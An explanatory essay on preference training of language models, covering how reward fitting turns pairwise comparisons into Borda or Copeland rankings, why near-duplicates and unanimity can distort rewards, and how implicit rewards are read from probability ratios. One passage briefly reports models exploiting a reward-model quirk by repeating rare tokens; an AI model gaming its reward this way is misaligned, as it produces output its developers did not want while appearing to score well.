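# What an aligned language model's answer probabilities reveal about the preferences it was trained on

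## Answer probabilities and how preference training changes them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible continuation. Companies first train the model to predict text, then train it further so that people like its answers. They often do this by asking people to choose between pairs of answers and shifting the model's probabilities toward the chosen ones. Whether the finished model can be read as a record of those people's preferences depends on how the training works and on what "a record of preferences" means.

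### From tokens to whole answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, as *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

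Suppose a prompt asks for one drink, and the reference model, which is the model before preference training, gives scores of 1.79 for coffee, 1.10 for tea and 0 for water. The exponentials of these scores are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Real answers are usually many tokens long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. If a model assigns 0.05 to "Green", then 0.9 to "tea", then 0.8 to the marker that ends the answer, the answer "Green tea" has probability 0.036. An answer of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of only about 0.00003. The absolute probability of a long answer therefore means little, and researchers mostly compare answers using ratios or logarithms of their probabilities. The same drink can also be worded in many ways, but the drinks example treats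 each drink as a single answer.

Picking a token is a separate step from computing the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a greedy decoder takes the most probable token, so it would answer "coffee" every time. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would answer "tea" about three times in ten. Someone who saw only greedy output would not know that "tea" had a probability of 0.3.

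A setting called temperature, written T, controls how sharp the distribution is when the software samples from it. The software divides every score by T before the softmax. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) writes this equivalently as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. In the drinks example, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) tests models at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, where 0 means greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.1 is already close to greedy for the drinks, since coffee gets 0.999. Many systems also cut off the least probable tokens, because a very unlikely token can derail a text. Keeping only the top two drinks would remove water and raise coffee to 0.67.

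Lowering the temperature can change which whole answer is most likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that sharpening each token's distribution is different from sharpening the distribution over complete answers. For example, another model might start with "Coffee" (0.4) or "Iced" (0.6), and continue "Iced" with "tea" or "water" at even odds. Its whole answers then have probabilities 0.4 for coffee and 0.3 for each iced drink. Sampling token by token at T = 0.5 gives coffee 0.31 and the iced drinks 0.35 each, so coffee becomes the least likely answer. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities and rescaling would have given coffee 0.47. Sampling at T = 1 with no cut-off gives the model's own distribution over answers, but this is not always possible. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for people using models through code, notes that reasoning models, which work through intermediate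 steps before they answer, do not support the temperature setting.

### The stages of training

In this example, 51% of people rank coffee over tea over water, and 49% rank tea over water over coffee. They compare each pair of drinks equally often. Coffee beats both tea and water by 51 to 49, and everyone prefers tea to water. Yet coffee is the first choice of only a slim majority and the last choice of everyone else. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with five people, three colours and a margin of three to two.

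These people have no say in the first stage, pretraining. It fits the model to a huge body of text, mostly from the web, by raising the probability of each token that came next. The model learns how texts continue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might continue with more questions about capitals. If a pretrained model gives coffee a high probability, it does so because coffee is common in its training text.

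All training after pretraining is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the texts are now questions with answers, so the model learns to answer. The resulting model is usually the reference model for the training that follows.

Then developers collect comparisons. Labelers see a prompt with two answers, usually generated by the model itself, and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. They give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that its information might be out of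 date. The labeler chose the second. Such a choice is only relative, because labelers pick one answer even when both are wrong. Some interfaces let labelers mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce this to a plain win or loss before training on it.

The next step turns the comparisons into a reward, a number for each answer that predicts how much people prefer it. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. To fit it, developers need some rule that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

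P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that two assumptions behind this model fail in practice, namely that only reward differences matter and that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also tends to prefer A to C). The drinks example does not fit the model, even though each person's ranking is transitive and so is the majority's. Coffee beats tea and water by the same margin, so the formula would require tea and water to have equal rewards. People would then split evenly between the two, but everyone prefers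 tea. No set of rewards reproduces all these comparisons, so the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

In the last stage the language model generates answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score belongs to the whole answer and not to single tokens, which is why the distribution over whole answers is the natural place to look for traces of preference. The algorithm does not chase the reward alone. It maximises

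average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and average this over the trained model's answers. If training moved the drinks from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.55, 0.39 and 0.06, the divergence would be about 0.024. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the trained model favours answers that the reference model considered unlikely.

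β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small β lets the reward dominate. Notation varies, unfortunately. Liu and colleagues write τ for the same quantity, while Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use β for its inverse, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Lambert mentions a case of the first problem, in which models repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. But the penalty also makes it harder to read preferences off the trained model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that it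 leaves the model somewhere between an unaligned text predictor and a model that always gives the answer with the highest win rate. Coffee's initial 0.6 therefore still affects the trained model's probabilities, regardless of what people think of coffee.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. DPO aims at the same penalised objective, but replaces the reward with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference model's.

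OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022, with roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Newer recipes are longer. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then added reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Several 2026 models were made by merging specialist models trained for separate skills; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Most implementations still include the penalty, but the reference model may now be a checkpoint from the middle of the process. An outsider who wants to know what preference training changed needs that checkpoint and may not be able to get it.

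### Three claims about what the distribution encodes

People who say that a model's distribution "encodes preferences" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The table uses the drinks example, and the trained model's numbers are made up.

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained model | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
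| Trained divided by reference | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| People's first choices | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

The most literal claim is that the probabilities equal shares of preference. If people choose coffee over tea by 51 to 49, the model's probabilities for coffee and tea should also be in the ratio 51 to 49. This is a clear target for two answers, but with three drinks it cannot hold for every pair, for the same reason that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit. Tea and water would need equal probabilities, even though everyone prefers tea. The shares would have to be calculated another way, for instance from the fitted rewards. Even then, the trained probabilities would also depend on the reference model, because each one is the answer's reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward.

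A more modest claim is that the change from the reference model orders answers by preference. This claim concerns how much training raised or lowered an answer's probability, however probable the answer is now. In the table, coffee is still the most likely answer, but its probability has fallen, and tea's has risen the most. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the ratios in the third row rank answers by Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can disagree with a majority vote, as it does here, where tea ranks above coffee although 51% of people prefer coffee. The word "preference" in this claim therefore assumes a particular way of combining people's preferences.

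The remaining claim is that samples from the model reproduce a population's spread of views. If so, a model asked for a drink a thousand times at T = 1 should name coffee about 510 times, tea about 490 times and water never. Testing this claim requires a survey of what people would answer themselves, whereas testing the other two requires comparison data.

What people would say can differ from what they want a model to say. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. They argue that a model should know about it, but that nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers. This seems right for questions of fact, and it is a reason not to want the model's probabilities to match the share of people who hold each belief. The comparisons may not record those shares anyway, since a labeler who checks the facts will mark down a false answer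 however many people believe it. The argument is much weaker for drinks, where a model that always names coffee leaves out 49% of people, and for political and moral questions on which people disagree without anyone being mistaken.

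## What the learned reward keeps of people's comparisons

Any information in people's comparisons that the learned rewards lose is also missing from the trained distribution. How much the rewards keep depends mainly on whether the comparisons come from one person or from people who disagree.

### One annotator

The best case is a single annotator who follows the Luce choice rule, an assumption from mathematical psychology. Such a person has an implicit preference distribution, written p*, which gives every answer a positive number, with all the numbers adding up to 1. Offered answers A and B, the person picks A with probability

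p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B))

If someone's implicit distribution is 0.5 for coffee, 0.3 for tea and 0.2 for water, they pick coffee over tea in 62.5% of comparisons (0.5 out of 0.8) and tea over water in 60%.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that reward training recovers this distribution. If there are enough comparisons and they cover every pair, the exponential of the best-fitting reward is proportional to p*. The fit is best when the predicted choice probability equals the actual one for every pair. The predicted probability is a logistic function of r_A − r_B, and under the Luce rule the actual probability is the same function of log p*(A) − log p*(B). The two differences must therefore be equal, so r − log p* is the same constant for every answer. Taking the exponential of each reward and dividing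 by the sum of the exponentials removes the constant and gives the Luce shares, which equal p* for this annotator. In the example, the rewards are 0, −0.51 and −0.92, their exponentials are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the shares are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked this with a simulated annotator who judges numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's distribution has two peaks, a narrow one at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wider one at 2.5 with 60%. They trained a small neural network on 32,768 comparisons between randomly drawn numbers, and its exponentiated rewards reproduced both peaks. Single numbers are an easy case, though. Their later language experiment used the same number of comparisons for sentences of up to 50 tokens from a 30,000-token vocabulary, which is very few for so many possible sentences.

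The Luce rule is also doubtful for text, because long sentences have tiny probabilities however much people like them. In one simulation, the annotator's implicit distribution came from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. This annotator should favor long sentences, but under the Luce rule it picked short ones over long ones 97% of the time. Adjusting each probability for length (raising it to the power of 1 divided by the number of tokens) reduced that to 5%. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that for a whole family of such rules, training recovers p* as long as it assumes the rule the annotator follows. Recovering a distribution from the rewards therefore requires knowing how annotators choose, which is an empirical question.

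The result no longer holds when two annotators make the comparisons but the model is trained as if there were only one. Dumoulin and colleagues call this annotator misspecification. In their example, one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. Each comparison of two temperatures goes to one of them at random, and nobody records which. The model trained on these comparisons produces lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. Lukewarm coffee does well in the comparisons because each person picks it over the other's favourite.

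The same thing happened with sentences. When half the comparisons came from a simulated annotator who liked short sentences and half from one who liked long sentences, the trained model often wrote medium-length ones. When all the comparisons came from a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. So one person with mixed tastes makes different comparisons from a group of people with different tastes, and a single set of rewards can represent only the one person. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but they had to specify the number of groups in advance, and their method failed on sentences.

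### A divided population

Most preference datasets pool comparisons from many annotators. The learned rewards then keep only each answer's Borda score. To see why, suppose that every answer can have any reward, annotators compare all pairs equally often, and there are enough comparisons to know P(A over B), the share of people who prefer A to B.

1. For each pair, the training loss is −P(A over B) × log σ(r_A − r_B) − P(B over A) × log σ(r_B − r_A), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.
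2. Raising r_A slightly changes this loss at the rate σ(r_A − r_B) − P(A over B). This is A's predicted win rate against B minus its actual win rate.
3. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero over all of A's opponents, since otherwise a change in r_A would lower the loss. A's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
4. Now include in each average a comparison of the answer with itself, which counts as half a win in both the prediction and the data. A's predicted average is then f(r_A), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r) over the rewards r of all the answers. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t. An answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

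Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 3 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the theorem to language models and showed that it applies whenever something the data does not record, such as the annotator's identity, affects the choices. Developers often add a penalty on large rewards so that the fit has a solution. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the ranking by Borda score still holds with this penalty.

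In the drinks example, coffee's Borda score is 0.51, because it wins 51% of comparisons against tea and 51% against water. Tea wins 49% against coffee and 100% against water, which averages to 0.745. Water wins 49% against coffee and 0% against tea, which averages to 0.245. With coffee's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.71 for tea and −0.80 for water.

| | People's choices | Fitted model's prediction |
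|---|---|---|
| Coffee over tea | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Coffee over water | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Tea over water | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fit reproduces every drink's average but not the preferences within any of the three pairs. It predicts that two thirds of people prefer tea to coffee, when a majority prefers coffee. The arithmetic that recovers a single annotator's distribution gives Luce shares of 0.29 for coffee, 0.58 for tea and 0.13 for water. These add up to 1, but they match neither people's first choices nor anyone's own ranking.

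It is debatable whether tea should win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this kind of result counterintuitive. In their example with five people, red beats blue by 7 Borda points to 6, although three of the five rank blue first. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics of the rule reply that it favours bland answers. Tea seems a reasonable choice at 51 to 49, since nobody ranks it last. But it would keep the highest reward until coffee's majority reached two thirds, and at 65% the case for overruling that majority is much weaker. The rewards alone do not show that a majority preferred coffee. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer rather than one, which would at least record that coffee divides people.

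### Near-duplicate answers

Tea's lead also depends on water being in the comparisons. If annotators compared only coffee and tea, coffee would have the higher reward. More generally, an answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with, and for a language model those are usually answers the model generated.

Suppose the list includes both tap water and bottled water, and people split evenly between the two. Tea is now compared with two drinks that it always beats. Although nobody's opinion of any drink has changed, tea's fitted reward rises from 0.71 to about 1.20, with coffee still at 0, and each water's reward rises from −0.80 to about −0.62.

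Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit has this weakness in general. In their terms, it is not robust to approximate clones, which means that adding an answer very similar to an existing one can noticeably change some rewards. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for language models because they tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The number of paraphrases reflects how the model samples, so it should not count as evidence about what people prefer.

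As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each answer a weight and multiplying each comparison's loss by the weights of its two answers. An answer's weight is the fraction of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Distance can be measured, for instance, between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts' meanings. In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square and the data contains three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the last corner is added, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, while the weights of the other two corners change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. For the drinks, if coffee, tea and water each have a third of the weight and the two waters share theirs, the fitted rewards return to 0, 0.71 and −0.80.

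They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. With the weighted loss, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the averages.

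This example uses one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say that it does not show how common the problem is in practice. The guarantee also assumes many comparisons for each pair of answers, but a newly generated answer usually appears in only one. The weights also depend on a good measure of distance. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may have similar embeddings, and it would be a mistake to treat them as copies.

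### Unanimous preferences

If every answer can have any reward, the learned reward keeps a unanimous preference. For example, if everyone prefers tea to water, tea does at least as well as water against any third drink, so it gets the higher Borda score. But a real reward model uses a single network to score all answers from their features, so changing one answer's reward changes others too.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can reverse a preference that everyone shares. The proof uses linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's numerical features. Annotators also rank answers by weighted sums, each with their own weights. Three answers have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of annotators add the two features, and everyone else wants as little as possible of the first one, so the two groups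 rank the answers in opposite orders. The best-fitting reward depends only on the first feature. A fourth answer, with features (−0.01, 0.02), is a near-copy of the last one. Everyone prefers the copy to the original, the majority because its features add up to more than 0 and the minority because it has less of the first feature. But the learned reward still depends almost only on the first feature, so the model ranks the copy lower. (The full proof makes near-copies of all three answers and shows that small enough changes barely affect the fit.) *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the example fails the majority as well, since a linear reward could have reproduced the majority's ranking and the best fit does not.

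*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example of what goes wrong. A single annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and compares three answers with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator's scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the third answer is slightly better than the second. The reward model's weights must form a vector of length 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the first answer, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature. The fit therefore puts nearly all of the weight on that feature, and the third answer's reward falls to about −0.01, below the second's. The limit on the weights makes the fit favor the comparisons that affect the loss most. When several annotators disagree, no explicit limit is needed for this to happen, because large reward differences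 on disputed pairs already increase the loss.

Halpern and colleagues describe linear rewards as a convenient special case, since developers often train the features along with the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upward, given suitable limits on their parameters. None of these proofs shows how often it happens in deployed systems. Full agreement is rare among hundreds of annotators, but it is more likely when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against a list of rules. An answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still have the higher reward.

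There are several ways to repair this, at least for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule that respects unanimous preferences, and also respects the majority ranking when that ranking is consistent and a linear reward can express it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit on both synthetic and real data, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers is still an open problem. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. If the comparisons point evenly in all directions of the feature space and all have the same length, a linear reward respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still contradict the majority.

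### Majority labels

The Borda result assumes that training uses the share of votes on each side of a comparison. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems instead take a majority vote on each pair and discard the split. Training then treats a pair decided 51 to 49 the same as a unanimous one.

This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, as applying the proof above to these all-or-nothing labels shows. In the drinks example, coffee wins both of its contests, tea wins one and water wins none, so coffee now has the highest reward and tea the second highest. A step in data cleaning caused this change, since the people and their preferences are the same as before. The gaps between the rewards also lose their meaning. Since no label contradicts the ranking, larger gaps always fit the labels better, and their final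 size depends on the penalty for large rewards or on when training stops.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward training in general to finding Copeland winners. That fits training on majority labels, but when the labels are vote shares, the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count. The paper also notes that several answers often tie under Copeland's rule, and proposes choosing an answer at random, with carefully set probabilities, as maximal lotteries do.

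Many datasets have only one annotator per pair, so no majority can be counted. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that standard training respects majorities when each pair has one annotator. But a single label can easily differ from the majority's view. Suppose a different random person labels each pair of drinks once. Tea always beats water, and coffee has a nearly even chance against each of them. Tea then wins the most contests 49% of the time and coffee 26% of the time, and in the remaining 25% each drink wins once. A large dataset of similar questions may average this out, but the ranking for any one question depends partly on chance.

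Whether developers should discard annotators' disagreement depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, giving evidence about some matter, and deciding with authority on behalf of the public. A majority label is usually fine when annotators stand in for the designers or report on an objective fact, because disagreement is then mostly error. If the labels are meant to show what a community thinks, the disagreement is part of what developers need to measure. If annotators have authority, majority rule is a natural default but needs a moral argument. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first group, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.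 Rewards learned from such labels are weak evidence of the public's preferences, however the developers combine the labels.

### Whether the labels express preferences

A more basic objection is that some labels express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They sort annotations into four kinds:

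- Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no view and respond because the task requires it.
- Constructed preferences are judgments that people put together on the spot, and that change with the wording or with whatever comes to mind.
- Measurement artifacts come from the task itself, for instance when an annotator misreads it.
- Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and across wordings, and help predict what the person will choose elsewhere.

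The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. Pairs of very similar items rated by the same person counted as inconsistent if their scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of 673 pairs were. One PRISM annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the same request in different words.

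Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences and 9% artifacts, and one case to be a genuine but unsettled preference. These percentages cover only inconsistent answers, so they do not show that most annotations are non-attitudes. Scores are also a harsher test of consistency than comparisons, because someone who rates a reply 60 one day and 80 the next may still prefer it to the same alternative on both days.

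Inconsistent ratings did not average out in PluriHarms. Annotators who were less consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

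The Bradley–Terry model allows for wavering. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, which training can use. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they argue that the model provides no way to distinguish such a person from one who has no view or one who responds to the order in which the answers appear.

In the drinks example, a 51 to 49 split between coffee and tea could come from two camps with firm tastes, or from people who do not care and pick almost at random. The reward is fitted to the same number in both cases. Asking the same people again a week later would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm tastes would repeat their choices and indifferent people would do so only about half the time. Swapping the order of the drinks or rewording the question would reveal people whose choice depends on the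 presentation. Datasets rarely include such repeats, although Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items would help.

Forced choices also hide whether people would be happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not, with three people judging each question. On 79% of 107 questions, a majority accepted at least two of the answers, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most judges accepted. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of the questions. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive, as are questions where more than one answer is defensible, such as the date of Malaysia's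 independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963.

Annotators may understand the same question differently, and repeating it would not reveal this. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Coyne finds that many instructions leave room for such misunderstandings because they call for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without specifying whether annotators should apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. To detect the different readings, researchers would have to interview annotators about how they understood the question, or test statistically whether the same item works differently in different groups. If the readings differ, clearer instructions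 would help more than a better voting rule.

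## How the reward becomes a change in probabilities, and how to read it back

Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's fitted reward. Anyone who knows both models' probabilities for an answer can divide the trained model's by the reference model's to get this factor, and recover the reward from it.

### The trained distribution

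The training objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. If the model could adopt any distribution over the answers to a prompt, the best one would be

trained(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where y is an answer and Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues, who credit the result to earlier work, prove it roughly as follows:

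1. For any candidate distribution q, the objective is the average of reward(y) − β log(q(y) / reference(y)) over answers drawn from q.
2. Taking logarithms in the formula above and rearranging gives reward(y) = β log(trained(y) / reference(y)) + β log Z.
3. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ trained).
4. Z does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when q equals the trained distribution.

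For the drinks, with the rewards fitted to people's comparisons and β = 1, the calculation is:

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.71 | −0.80 |
| Reference × exp(reward) | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.045 |
| Trained probability | 0.478 | 0.486 | 0.036 |
| Trained divided by reference | 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.36 |
| Logarithm of that ratio | −0.23 | 0.48 | −1.03 |

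The reference model would score 0.13 on the objective, and the trained distribution scores 0.23. A model that always answered "tea" would get the highest reward, but its divergence of 1.20 would lower its score to −0.49.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one answer to another would raise the objective. In the table, this difference is log Z, or 0.23, for all three drinks.

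### The reward as evidence

The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, in which a prior probability times the strength of the evidence gives, after rescaling, a posterior probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as actual Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence and the trained model as an approximation of the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are two to one for coffee and the evidence favours tea by 2.03 to one, so the posterior odds are almost even. Their closeness to the population's 51 to 49 split is a coincidence, because a reference model with different initial odds would have given another result.

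Filtering produces the same distribution without training. If we take 1,000 answers from the reference model and keep every "tea", 49% of the "coffee" answers and 22% of the "water" answers, about 300 teas, 295 coffees and 22 waters remain. The trained model gives these answers in the same proportions. Korbak and colleagues list this filtering as one way to sample from the posterior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights are inaccessible. An outsider who sees only a system's answers therefore cannot tell whether its developer trained the model or filtered its output.

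Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates two ways to fail. Developers can define the wrong target distribution, for instance through a reward that misrepresents people's preferences, or they can define the right target and fail to reach it. Reading the reward back can expose a wrong target only if training came close to that target.

The analogy is limited because, unlike in ordinary Bayesian inference, more data doesn't by itself make the evidence stronger. A hundred annotators and ten thousand annotators with the same vote shares lead to the same fitted rewards, and the developer chooses β separately. So a trained probability of 0.486 for tea is not a degree of belief that people prefer tea.

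It is also debatable whether training should preserve the prior. Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should keep a varied distribution even if one answer is best. This seems right for a model of text, but less so for a system that has to choose an action, because a decision-maker rarely gains by picking at random. If developers want varied answers, they could reward variety directly. On that view, the penalty mainly keeps training stable, and anyone inferring preferences from the model's probabilities should remove the effect of coffee's initial 0.6.

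### Reading the reward back

Step 2 of the proof already contains the inversion. The implicit reward of an answer is

β × log(trained(y) / reference(y))

and it differs from the reward used in training by β log Z, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the table, tea's log-ratio is 0.71 above coffee's and water's is 0.80 below it. These are the fitted reward differences. The raw probabilities would have suggested that tea and coffee were equally good.

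The ratio also ranks answers by Borda score, because the fitted rewards do (as proved in the previous section) and the ratio, exp(reward/β)/Z, increases with the reward. Raw probabilities may not rank answers this way. At β = 2, the formula gives almost exactly the made-up distribution from the first section's table, in which coffee is the most likely answer but tea has the highest ratio.

The reference model still has some influence after we divide by its probabilities, because it often supplies the answers that labelers compare. The ratio then follows what Halpern and colleagues describe as a Borda score weighted by the reference probabilities. In the drinks example, 60% of each drink's opponents would be coffee, and tea's score would fall from 0.745 to 0.544, counting a drink's comparison with itself as half a win. Tea would still come first, but in a closer case the choice of opponents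 could change the order.

For β = 1, rescaling the ratios to add up to 1 gives 0.29, 0.58 and 0.13, the Luce shares of the fitted rewards. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) interprets this rescaled ratio as the information that turns the reference model into the trained one. It also reports that the preferences in real instruction-following datasets fit this ratio better than they fit the target model's own probabilities, which is some evidence for reading preferences from the ratio.

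The constant β log Z cancels when two answers share a prompt, but not when they come from different prompts. Suppose another prompt asks for a snack, and the reference model gives cake 0.9 and crackers 0.1. Cake has the same reward as tea, 0.71, and crackers have a reward of 0. Training raises cake's probability only to 0.95 because it was already so high that it had little room to grow. Cake's log-ratio is therefore 0.05, compared with 0.48 for tea. A reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that people like tea much more than cake.

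Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. A prompt with three excellent answers can therefore have the same answer probabilities as one with three terrible answers, and nothing in the trained model shows which is which. This is less of a loss than it seems, because the labelers' comparisons never contained that information.

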